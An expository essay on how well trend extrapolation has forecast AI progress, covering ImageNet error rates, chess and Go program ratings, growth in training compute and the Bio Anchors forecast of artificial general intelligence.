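AI Impacts considers the logarithm and the reciprocal more plausible scales than the raw error, because cutting the error from 2 to 1 per cent should be harder than cutting it from 50 to 49 per cent. The reciprocal gives a forecast of 2059. Both scales would have led to worse forecasts than the raw error, because the problem was the slope.

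The table below shows the calculation repeated after each contest. Each calculation starts from the latest result and uses the average yearly change since 2010. A date of 2014.3 means about four months after the 2014 contest.

| Latest contest used | Straight line reaches 5.1% | Exponential reaches 5.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2019.6 | 2029.2 |
| 2012 | 2013.9 | 2016.3 |
| 2013 | 2014.2 | 2015.8 |
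| 2014 | 2014.3 | 2014.8 |

AlexNet's result alone moved the forecast almost six years earlier on one scale and thirteen on the other. A forecaster who dismissed it as a lucky outlier and kept the old slope would have ignored the most useful observation in the series. The other teams evidently did not dismiss it, since most entrants in 2013 used convolutional networks.

A forecaster who excluded the older methods and used only the results from 2012 to 2014 would have predicted that the error rate would fall below the human figure four to seven months after the 2014 contest. The contest's results were out by September, so the predicted date would have been early 2015. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94 per cent, to its authors' knowledge the first published result below the human figure.

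This forecast was easy to get right because the error had to fall by only a quarter more, whereas in 2011 it had to fall by four-fifths. Three results are also too few to determine the shape of the curve. The straight line from 2012 to 2014 gives an impossible error of less than zero by 2016. The exponential predicts 4.3 per cent for 2015, above the actual winning error of 3.57 per cent, and 1.7 per cent for 2017, below the actual 2.25 per cent.

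The 2011 hindcast also uses a threshold that nobody could have used at the time, because the figure for human performance dates from 2014. The later forecast is fairer because Russakovsky and colleagues published that figure before any program had passed it. They also predicted that people would soon need considerable effort, expertise and time to beat the best programs.

### What the human figure measured

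The 5.1 per cent error rate came from one annotator, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images. For each image, the annotator chose up to five categories from a list of 1,000, with 13 example photographs beside each category, which took about a minute. GoogLeNet's error rate on the same images was 6.8 per cent. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, had an error rate of 12.0 per cent, largely because they overlooked the right category in the list.

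The first annotator's error rate of 5.1 per cent was measured on 1,500 images, which gives it a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 6 per cent. The February 2015 result of 4.94 per cent was therefore too close to show that the program was better than even this one person. ResNet's error rate later that year, 3.57 per cent, was clearly lower.

Reasonable definitions of human performance could put the date when programs matched people anywhere from 2012 to 2017, depending on which people are chosen and how much practice they had. The 2013 winner beat the second annotator's error rate of 12.0 per cent, and AI Impacts sets a more lenient standard for a beginner, which AlexNet met in 2012. Of the 204 images that both annotators labelled, both were wrong on only 2.4 per cent. The 2017 winner, which is not in the table, reached that level, but none of the winners in the table did. This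 comparison is rough, because GoogLeNet's results suggest that those 204 images were easier than average.

The person and the program also made different mistakes. The contest included 120 breeds of dog, and more than a third of the first annotator's errors came from confusing similar kinds of animal. Without those errors the human rate would have been about 3.2 per cent. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects, colour-filtered photographs, and drawings or toys, all of which rarely confused the annotator. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* warns that its result does not show that machines recognise objects better than people in general.

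### The first collections of AI trends

By 2017 researchers were gathering such results for forecasting and policy. In June the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an online civil liberties group, launched AI Progress Measurement to learn which kinds of AI would soon need legal, political or technical attention. Its staff collected scores from blog posts, review articles, websites and research papers in a public notebook that anyone could add to. The problems it covered included games, reading comprehension, computer vision and writing programs. In 2018 Data Skeptic's *Progress in AI* recommended the notebook to anyone who wanted to forecast AI trends, but EFF had already stopped updating it.

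Stanford's AI Index, announced in November 2017 with EFF among its data suppliers, lasted longer. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) combined technical results with measures of activity, such as conference attendance and investment in start-ups. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) still tracked ImageNet, using scores from research papers instead of contest results. It also reported top-1 accuracy, which allows only one guess per image and so leaves more room for improvement. Some of the papers used extra training data, so a line joining their scores to those of the contest winners partly reflects a change in the rules.

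Miles Brundage, who published short-term AI forecasts so that others could check them, named both projects as signs that people were taking AI forecasting more seriously. The projects made it much easier to draw a trend line, but whoever collected the data still had to decide which abilities to include, and each ability needed a test that researchers already used.

A practitioner in 2015 could have correctly predicted from the ImageNet results that programs would soon make very few errors on the contest's images. That prediction would have been more useful than the 2014 judgement of Russakovsky and colleagues that the dataset was "far from saturated", which they based on the categories on which programs still did poorly. The organisers ended the classification contest in 2017, and many language benchmarks have since become saturated too.

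The practitioner also had evidence that the new networks were useful beyond labelling whole images. In object detection, where a program must find and name every object in a picture, the winning score rose from 22.6 to 43.9 out of 100 between 2013 and 2014. Russakovsky and colleagues found that larger training sets explained only a small part of the increase. It was reasonable to expect networks trained on large datasets to replace hand-designed methods in other fields, but this was a judgement about the method, and nobody could predict from the slope of the ImageNet line when it would happen.

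The image results also did not indicate when a program would write an essay or hold a conversation, two of the best-known abilities of AI systems in the 2020s. At the launch of the AI Index, the computer scientist Yoav Shoham told Stanford News (2017) that computers still lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. The ImageNet score had improved more than twelvefold since 2010, but it did not measure common sense.

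## Chess and Go programs against human champions

Board games avoid two problems with ImageNet, where the error rate could not fall below zero and the human error rate used for comparison came from one annotator. Programs and people can play each other and be rated on the same scale, which has no upper limit, and the human champion was an obvious threshold long before any program came close. Extending a straight line predicted the chess champion's defeat to within about three years, but informed people disagreed about whether the Go champion's defeat was a few years away or more than ten.

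### Elo ratings

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess. It estimates a player's strength from wins, losses and draws, and only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player leads another by D points, and a draw counts as half a win, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, 230 points gives 79 per cent and 400 points gives 91 per cent. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The scale is therefore logarithmic, and a program that gains the same number of points each year follows a straight line.

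Ratings have one weakness for this purpose. Chess programs mostly played other programs, so their ratings could drift away from those of human players.

### Chess ratings and Deep Blue

Katja Grace found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) that chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, fairly smoothly until the last five years. In a 1994 article, L. Stephen Coles had calculated a gain of about 40 points a year since 1960.

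The best programs had a rating of about 2,000 in 1980. The highest rating any human had reached by then was Bobby Fischer's 2,785, in 1972. At 50 points a year, programs would have reached it in about 1996, and at 40 points a year, in about 2000. Both slopes use results from after 1980, so this isn't a proper hindcast. Coles did make a real forecast by extending his chart beyond about 1993, but that was only a few years before the champion's defeat. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* describes the extension as approximately correct.

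In February 1996, world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost the first game of a match against IBM's Deep Blue but won the match 4–2, according to the Internet Chess Club (2025). IBM heavily upgraded the machine, and in May 1997 it won a rematch 3½–2½.

Six games are a poor measure of strength. Deep Blue's two wins, one loss and three draws imply a lead of about 58 Elo points, with a standard error of about 110. That error is equivalent to more than two years of progress at the usual rate. AI Impacts notes that the result doesn't show Deep Blue was the better player overall.

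The Swedish Chess Computer Association rates programs from thousands of games on standard hardware. On its list, the top program did not pass the highest human rating until 2006, nine years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue's special chess chips probably explain part of that gap. A forecaster therefore had to decide whether to predict the best machine a large company could build or the best program someone could run at home.

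AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list between 1984 and 2018. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled four years. It came when the association moved to faster computers and a strong new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead.

### Why faster computers gained rating points

A chess program lists its possible moves, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on until it runs out of time. It then scores the final positions, mainly by adding up the values of the pieces and adjusting for where they stand. A player has about 35 legal moves, so each extra level multiplies the number of positions by about 35. But a program can abandon a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. In the best case, this cuts the number of positions to roughly its square root, so each extra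 level takes about six times as much computing (√35) instead of 35 times.

David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated the same factor of six in 1991. They also reported an experiment from the 1970s in which Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against each other, with search depth as the main difference between them. Between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000, each extra level was worth about 200 points. Together the two results give

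rating gain = 200 × log(new speed / old speed) / log 6

Computer speed grew exponentially, so the rating rose in a straight line. If speed doubles every two years, a sixfold increase takes 5.2 years and the rating rises by 39 points a year. If it doubles every 18 months, the rating rises by 52 points a year.

If those figures are right, hardware explains the whole observed trend and better programming contributed nothing, which Grace finds implausible. On equal hardware, a version of Rybka that led the field in 2006 rated about 200 points below a later version. Thompson's gains per level also shrank above 2,000 points. Grace's estimates are very noisy but consistent with hardware producing about half of the progress. A forecaster who relied on the formula would have got the date roughly right but given hardware too much credit.

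### Go before AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves, so even with the best possible pruning, searching one move deeper takes about 16 times as much computing. Scoring the positions is even harder. *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) explains that a stone's value depends on the whole board and on which groups of stones will survive. Faster processors did little to strengthen Go programs from about 2000 to 2006, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

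Go players measure differences in strength with handicap stones, which the weaker player places before the game starts. One stone is worth about one amateur grade. Amateurs start in the kyu grades, where lower numbers are better, and advance to the dan grades, where higher numbers are better. Professionals have separate dan grades. At the end of 1997 the leading program, Handtalk, took 11 handicap stones against each of three young players of about 6 dan and won two of the games. This put Handtalk at about 6 kyu, the level of a moderate club player.

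In 2006 programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no formula for scoring a position. The program simulates many games from the current position to the end, using random moves, and counts how often each first move leads to a win. As the counts build up, it spends more of its simulations on the promising moves. More computing power helped again, because more simulations gave better estimates. Grace reports gains of around 100 points for each doubling of computing power, though the gains shrank as programs grew stronger.

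Grace estimated that Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades. The program Zen kept close to that pace on a popular Go server after 2009. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that progress had slowed over the previous few years. By then the program Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap.

That win provides a starting point for a hindcast. Computer-go.info equates a top professional with a 9-dan amateur and counts a four-stone handicap as 3½ grades, which puts Crazy Stone at about 5½ amateur dan. A 2-dan professional equals 6⅔ amateur dan. The table starts from mid-2014 and applies three rates of progress: Grace's average, the average since Handtalk's games in 1997, and the rate that would have taken programs ten years to match a top professional.

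| Stones gained a year | Reaches a 2-dan professional | Reaches a top professional |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Late 2015 | End of 2017 |
| 0.6 | Mid-2016 | 2020 |
| 0.35 | Late 2017 | 2024 |

The slowest rate matches the forecast of Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone. He told *Wired* that such a win was a decade or more away, as Brundage reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). His forecast was reasonable if the recent slowdown continued.

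Others expected a shorter wait. In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend and predicted superhuman play within four years. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved one form of poker, told Brundage that it would take five years at most. Yamashita's date was only about a year too early, but Brundage concedes that the same calculation, repeated in 2015, would probably have given a later date, which would have been less accurate.

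### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo, from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, kept Monte Carlo tree search but chose and judged moves with deep convolutional networks, the method behind the ImageNet jump of 2012. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the stages of its training.

A policy network learned from 30 million positions to predict the moves of strong players. It picked the player's actual move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Without any search, the improved copy won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations a move.

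The team next trained a value network to estimate the chance of winning from a position. At first this network memorised whole games, because successive positions differ by only one stone but share the same result. The team solved this by generating 30 million new positions, each from a different game of self-play.

During a game, the policy network directs the search towards plausible moves. AlphaGo evaluates each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast simulated game. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui, its first professional opponent, than Deep Blue had against Kasparov.

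On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave that program a four-stone handicap. A version that ran on many machines beat the single-machine version 77 per cent of the time. In October 2015 the multi-machine version beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, although Fan won two of five faster informal games. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1, as The Christian Science Monitor's *What AlphaGo's win could mean* reported.

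### Whether AlphaGo was a jump

The fastest line in the table dates Fan Hui's defeat almost correctly but puts Lee Sedol's nearly two years too late. The programs' results against each other suggest that AlphaGo's strength was a larger surprise. Single-machine AlphaGo won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone while giving it four stones. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 210 rating points, or roughly 0.9 of an amateur grade, since Silver and colleagues equate 230 points with about one grade. Adding 3½ grades for the four stones puts single-machine AlphaGo about 4.4 grades above Crazy Stone, and the larger version about 5.3 grades above.

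That jump equals five years of progress at one stone a year, or nearly nine at 0.6 stones a year. Both are below AI Impacts' ten-year standard for a discontinuity. But the version that beat Lee was stronger still. Brundage put Lee at around 3,500 points and the larger version of October 2015 at well over 3,000, so reaching Lee's level meant gaining up to two more grades. The total of about seven grades equals seven years of progress at the faster rate and almost twelve at the slower one.

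These estimates also conflict with the handicap games, which put a top professional only 3½ grades above Crazy Stone. The programs had just five seconds a move in DeepMind's tournament, which may have hurt Crazy Stone more. Handicap stones may be a poor measure of large differences in strength. If the larger gap is right, a line through the older programs would have reached Lee's level in the early 2020s.

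Grace's survey supports the view that sudden gains are unusual. In the six areas of computing she studied, including chess and Go, improvement tended to be incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. However, her data end in 2013, before AlphaGo, which may have broken the trend.

Brundage accepts that AlphaGo was impressive but argues that much of the apparent jump came from using more people and hardware. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, whereas Grace lists earlier Go programs as the work of individuals, pairs and university groups. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors. Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 ordinary processors, and Crazy Stone used no graphics processors.

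Hardware made a large difference to AlphaGo's rating. In DeepMind's tests, the program ranged from about 2,200 points with one graphics processor to well over 3,000 with 280. Each doubling of hardware added roughly 100 points, much as it did for the older Go programs in Grace's survey. Brundage thought the version with one graphics processor would have been only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. That comparison is unfair to AlphaGo because it had two seconds a move in the hardware tests, while Crazy Stone had five in the tournament.

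The day before the match with Lee, Brundage published a forecast based on these tests. He extended the trend line of AlphaGo's rating against the number of graphics processors to account for about five minutes of thinking per move, which put the program at roughly Lee's level. He gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. AlphaGo's win agreed with his forecast but does not confirm the trend line, because DeepMind had also been improving the program since October.

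In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, agrees that AlphaGo contained little new technology but points out that it broke the trend in Go anyway. He thinks a series of small technical steps can still produce a sudden rise in playing strength. This is compatible with most of what Brundage says. Brundage wants to compare AlphaGo with a trend adjusted for money, data and effort, while Yudkowsky asks about the unadjusted trend that a forecaster would have seen.

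The unadjusted trend matters more for a dated forecast, unless the forecaster can also predict when a rich company will take an interest. Forecasters did have some warning. Programmers had begun trying convolutional networks in Go in late 2014, and by January 2016 an experimental version of Zen had briefly reached 7 dan, reportedly using neural networks. Facebook's program had gained two or three grades in a few months.

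Testing programs on equal hardware would settle much of the dispute over whether hardware or method caused the gains. Brundage suggested running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's and comparing AlphaGo with Facebook's program on the same machines. The two causes might still be hard to separate, because it was the networks that let a Go program make good use of so many graphics processors. Chess has the same problem. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposes matches between old and new programs at several levels of computing power, with a third program as a check. *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that a search of a large rating list found no old program running on a modern computer.

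Dated ratings from DeepMind for every internal version of AlphaGo would show whether the program improved steadily over many months or jumped when the team added one component. If it improved steadily, much of the jump that outsiders saw came from the project's secrecy, and a forecaster inside the company could have drawn a useful trend line.

Brundage wondered how much AlphaGo depended on its large collection of human games. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues described a version that learned without any, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. It beat its predecessor by 89 games to 11, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). Human games were therefore not essential, though they may have made the first version quicker to build.

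Other programs soon caught up with the best human players. Chou Chun-hsun, a 9-dan professional, had lost to a program in 2009 on a small board of 9 by 9 lines. In July 2017 he played two games each against Zen and CGI, two programs from outside DeepMind, on the full board without a handicap, and computer-go.info records that he lost all four. This was 16 months after Lee's defeat and about five months before the date given by the fastest line in the table. Zen's and CGI's developers could read how AlphaGo worked, so without DeepMind these wins would probably have come later.

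## Training compute and the forecasts built on it

AlphaGo used far more hardware than earlier Go programs, and in 2018 researchers began to chart the training compute of the best-known AI systems. Training compute is the amount of computation used to train a system, excluding what the finished system uses to play a game or answer a question. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. The metric has no upper limit, and programs from 1960 and 2026 can be plotted on the same axis. Forecasters have predicted the growth of training compute fairly well but have had much more trouble using it to predict what AI systems will be able to do.

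### Estimating training compute

Developers often keep the figure secret, so outsiders estimate it in one of two ways. They can count the arithmetic. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training takes about six operations per token for every adjustable number in the model. GPT-3, which the AI company OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and trained on about 300 billion tokens:

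6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP

Another way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips, their top speed, the fraction of that speed they reach in practice and the length of the run. The web discussion *My picture of the present in AI* gives an outside estimate for Claude Mythos, a 2026 model from the AI company Anthropic. It assumes about 200,000 chips, each capable of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40 per cent of that speed for three months. The result is 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but the number of chips and the length of the run are guesses.

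If training compute grows fivefold a year, a compute estimate that is wrong by a factor of two shifts the forecast date by only about five months.

### How the choice of systems changed the slope

In *AI and Compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, found that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, or grown more than elevenfold a year, though they had data on only 15 systems. The pace didn't last. GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 program that learned Go without human games. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced a more than 500-fold increase in the 31 months between them. Alex Lyzhov, who made this comparison in 2021, argued that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of over two years.

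*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) explained both results with a larger dataset of 123 systems. From late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, a few large companies trained systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as everyone else. A single trend line is too steep if it ends soon after this jump and too flat if it starts just after it, at AlphaGo Zero. With the two groups separated, compute doubled every 5.7 months for ordinary systems and every 9.9 months for the large ones.

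The start date mattered only when the line included data from before the trend changed. Training compute doubled about every 21 months before 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, so a line starting in those earlier decades would be much flatter. But moving the start of the later period from 2010 to 2012 changed the doubling time by only about 0.1 months.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many estimates. It recommended an estimate of four to five times a year for growth in training compute. For the ten largest models at any time, training compute had grown by 5.3 times a year since 2010, with a slowdown around 2018. The growth rate after the slowdown was 4.2 times a year without AlphaGo Zero and a related program, AlphaGo Master, and 3.3 times with them. Epoch AI preferred to leave them out because most of their compute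 went into simulating games.

Training compute for language models grew at yet another rate, by a factor of 9.5 a year from 2017 to 2024. These models started small and caught up with the largest AI systems around 2020. After that, training compute for the largest language models grew about fivefold a year.

GPT-4 provides a test of these slopes, which all use earlier data. It came out in March 2023, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 67 times as much as GPT-3. The table starts every line from GPT-3 in late May 2020 and shows when each would have reached GPT-4's training compute.

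| Source of the slope | Systems and period | Growth a year | Date of a run as large as GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez | 15 systems, 2012–2018 | 11.5× | February 2022 |
| Epoch AI | Ten largest at any time, 2010–June 2020 | 6.9× | Summer 2022 |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Ordinary systems, 2010–2022 | 4.3× | April 2023 |
| Epoch AI | All notable models, 2010–June 2020 | 3.2× | January 2024 |
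| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale systems, 2015–2022 | 2.3× | May 2025 |
| Lyzhov | Largest systems, 2018–2020 | Under 1.4× | After mid-2032 |

The trend for ordinary systems was only a month off in dating GPT-4's training run, while the large-scale trend, which had looked like the natural choice in 2022, was two years late. Sevilla and colleagues had warned that the slower growth of large systems might be noise, because their data included only 16 of them. A forecaster in 2020 who took Epoch AI's two slopes as a range would have made a good forecast, expecting a run of this size between the summer of 2022 and the start of 2024.

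The trend continued to hold. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute had grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The largest training run it knew of, for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Extending the trend from GPT-3 gives about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP at fourfold annual growth and 11 × 10²⁶ at fivefold.

It is less clear how long this growth can last. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, or about 80-fold every five years. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the training compute of the largest run grew fivefold a year, its share of the computing power of new chips would double every year, which can't continue for long.

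### The Bio Anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used trends like these to forecast when AI would match people at most mental work, a level often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Her report, known as Bio Anchors, estimated how much compute AGI would need and when developers would have that much.

Nobody knew how much training compute would be needed, so Cotra took several estimates from biology, called "anchors". Some were based on the computing capacity of the human brain and varied with whether the AI had to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead. Another was based on the number of calculations performed by all animal brains over the whole of evolution. Cotra then took a weighted average of the estimates. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, puts the gap in compute between GPT-3 and AGI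 at about twelve orders of magnitude.

She then forecast how fast developers would cover that distance. Three things determine the rate: how much they spend, how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic progress, which means better methods that reach the same performance with less compute. If methods become twice as efficient, a developer can do with one FLOP what used to take two. Multiplying physical compute by this gain gives effective compute, so

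growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar × algorithmic progress

Cotra expected algorithmic progress of about 1.3 times a year and total growth of 3.6 times a year, which leaves about 2.8 for spending and prices together. At a constant 3.6 times a year, twelve factors of ten take

12 / log₁₀ 3.6 = 12 / 0.556 = 21.6 years

and the date is about 2042. Cotra's median was later, 2053 in the retrospective, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly once training runs took up a noticeable share of the economy.

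### Why the forecast now looks late

Astral Codex Ten finds that most of Cotra's premises held up well. AI did improve mainly through more compute, and she came close on spending and the price of computing, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. Yet by 2026 most of the AGI forecasts in the debate ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and the retrospective calls her conclusion twenty years too late. Because AGI hasn't arrived, that verdict can only compare her forecast with current opinion.

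The retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions with Epoch AI's data. Effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, combining 3.6-fold growth in physical compute with a 3.0-fold gain from algorithms. The table below applies each correction to the simple calculation above.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute a year | Date at constant growth from 2020 |
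|---|---|---|
| As Cotra expected | 3.6× | 2042 |
| Physical compute corrected | 4.7× | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress corrected | 8.3× | 2033 |
| Both corrected | 10.7× | 2032 |

Algorithmic progress alone accounts for nine of the ten years. Crox got a similar result with a 2023 version of Tom Davidson's model, which also allowed for AI speeding up its own development. Using Epoch AI's figures in that model moved the date from 2043 to 2030.

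The anchors received most of the criticism at the time but mattered much less. If compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of compute needed changes the date by less than two years. According to Astral Codex Ten, dropping every anchor except the one based on a human brain planning hours to days ahead would barely have changed the forecast.

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of her model. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image-recognition programs published between 2012 and 2019. The newest program needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's score on ImageNet, so the compute required had halved about every 16 months, a gain of 1.7 times a year. Cotra lowered this rate to 1.3 because researchers had worked directly on the ImageNet score, and she expected slower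 progress on a broad ability that nobody could yet measure.

Her adjustment caused about a third of the error. The rest came from the ImageNet figure, which at 1.7 was already well below 3.0. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. By 2019, matching AlexNet was an easy task, and the largest reductions in the training compute it required had probably already been made.

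Some readers saw the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that the algorithmic forecast rested on one paper about image classifiers, though only as an aside while criticising Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had two more years of data and correctly expected faster progress. He also thought the model was overconfident because it treated algorithmic progress and the fall in computing prices as single numbers instead of ranges. The model put the chance of a date as early as 2026, the typical forecast, at less than 10 per cent.

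### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had treated AlphaGo as a break in the trend, rejected the method itself. In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, he distrusted the anchors and expected a new approach to AI that could not be modelled as a rate of algorithmic progress, much as engineers could not build an aeroplane in 1900 but could in 1920. He also argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, the many people looking for better ones would probably find them first. He therefore expected AGI before 2050 whether or not existing methods worked quickly.

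Astral Codex Ten replies that no such new approach had appeared by 2026. The largest change was reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and write out long intermediate steps before they answer. The retrospective considers this change too small to overturn a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude. But it accepts that Yudkowsky's argument for an earlier date was basically right, because existing methods improved faster than Cotra expected.

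The reply is weaker than it looks, because researchers can describe almost any improvement as a multiple of compute once they have measured it. Yudkowsky had partly questioned whether anyone could know that multiple beforehand. Cotra estimated it at 1.3 a year, and the later figure was 3.0.

### How fast algorithms improve

Even that later figure is uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. They first combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score C for each model. They then assumed that

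C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is the number of points gained when ln F rises by one, and b measures the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, ln F can fall by Δb/k without changing the score. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of

exp(Δb / k) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

Estimating k is difficult because compute and methods usually improve together. To separate the two, the team needed models of different sizes that shared the same methods and training data. They found only three suitable families, all versions of Meta's Llama, with four models in each. The first two families gave yearly gains of about five and four times, but Llama 3.1 gave twenty. Larger Llama 3.1 models improved less for each increase in compute, so under the formula, better methods account for more of the general progress. The full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

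That range is too wide to forecast a date. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, the increase of twelve orders of magnitude in Bio Anchors arrives in 2042 with no algorithmic progress, in 2029 if algorithms improve sixfold a year, and in 2025 if they improve fiftyfold a year. Since 2025 passed without AGI, either the fiftyfold estimate is too high or Bio Anchors underestimates the compute AGI requires.

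There may be no single yearly figure for how much compute better methods save. Ho and colleagues assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs, but they lacked the data to test this. If new methods help large runs more, experiments on small models will underestimate progress among leading models.

Researchers also disagree about how much of AI's improvement comes from better methods. In 2024 Epoch AI credited about two-thirds of the past decade's gains in language models to larger scale. *My picture of the present in AI* credits perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of overall progress to algorithms. The balance may have changed over time, but the second figure is only a guess.

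### Better models with less compute

A correct forecast of training compute can still lead to a poor prediction of when an ability will arrive. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 2.65 and GPT-4.5 scored 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of normal progress. Anyone who assumed that the next large improvement would need a larger training run would have predicted it too late.

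In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish announced that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used much less. A trend line that grows four- to fivefold a year from GPT-3 reaches 10²⁶ FLOP in 2024, and Grok 4 used five times that amount in 2025.

Anthropic said only that "most" of this year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more, so the outside estimate of about 10²⁷ for Mythos could still be right. Anthropic's figures also may not be typical, since it believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

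In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that algorithms had improved so fast that total training compute had become a much worse guide to ability than pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), he thinks a developer might stay among the leaders without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. A chart of the largest single run omits most of the compute that companies need for experiments and for producing training data, and those needs are why he still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

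Lawmakers, like forecasters, have to choose a compute threshold. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended lowering the figure to 10²⁵, but any fixed threshold will miss more of the models that matter as methods improve.

Algorithmic progress may also be accelerating. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, according to Globaia's summary, and guessed that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from AI helping the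 researchers. Anthropic's redactions make this hard for outsiders to check. If METR is right, a forecast that raises Cotra's 1.3 to a constant 3.0 may also be too slow.

### Erdil's case for starting from the task

In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) says he thinks forecasters should rely less on what AI can already do. He accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks on which AI has some minimal competence. For tasks AI can't do at all, he recommends asking how hard the task is, using the human brain as evidence of what would be enough to do it.

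Erdil's main evidence is a list of forecasts that turned out to be wrong. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Later writers described AI as a machine for making predictions, just before it began to generate text and images. A 2016 table of AI's abilities in the *Harvard Business Review* omitted programming, mathematics and answering questions. These failures support Erdil's point about new abilities, but they came from assuming that future AI would do the same kinds of tasks as the AI the writers knew, not from extending a fitted line.

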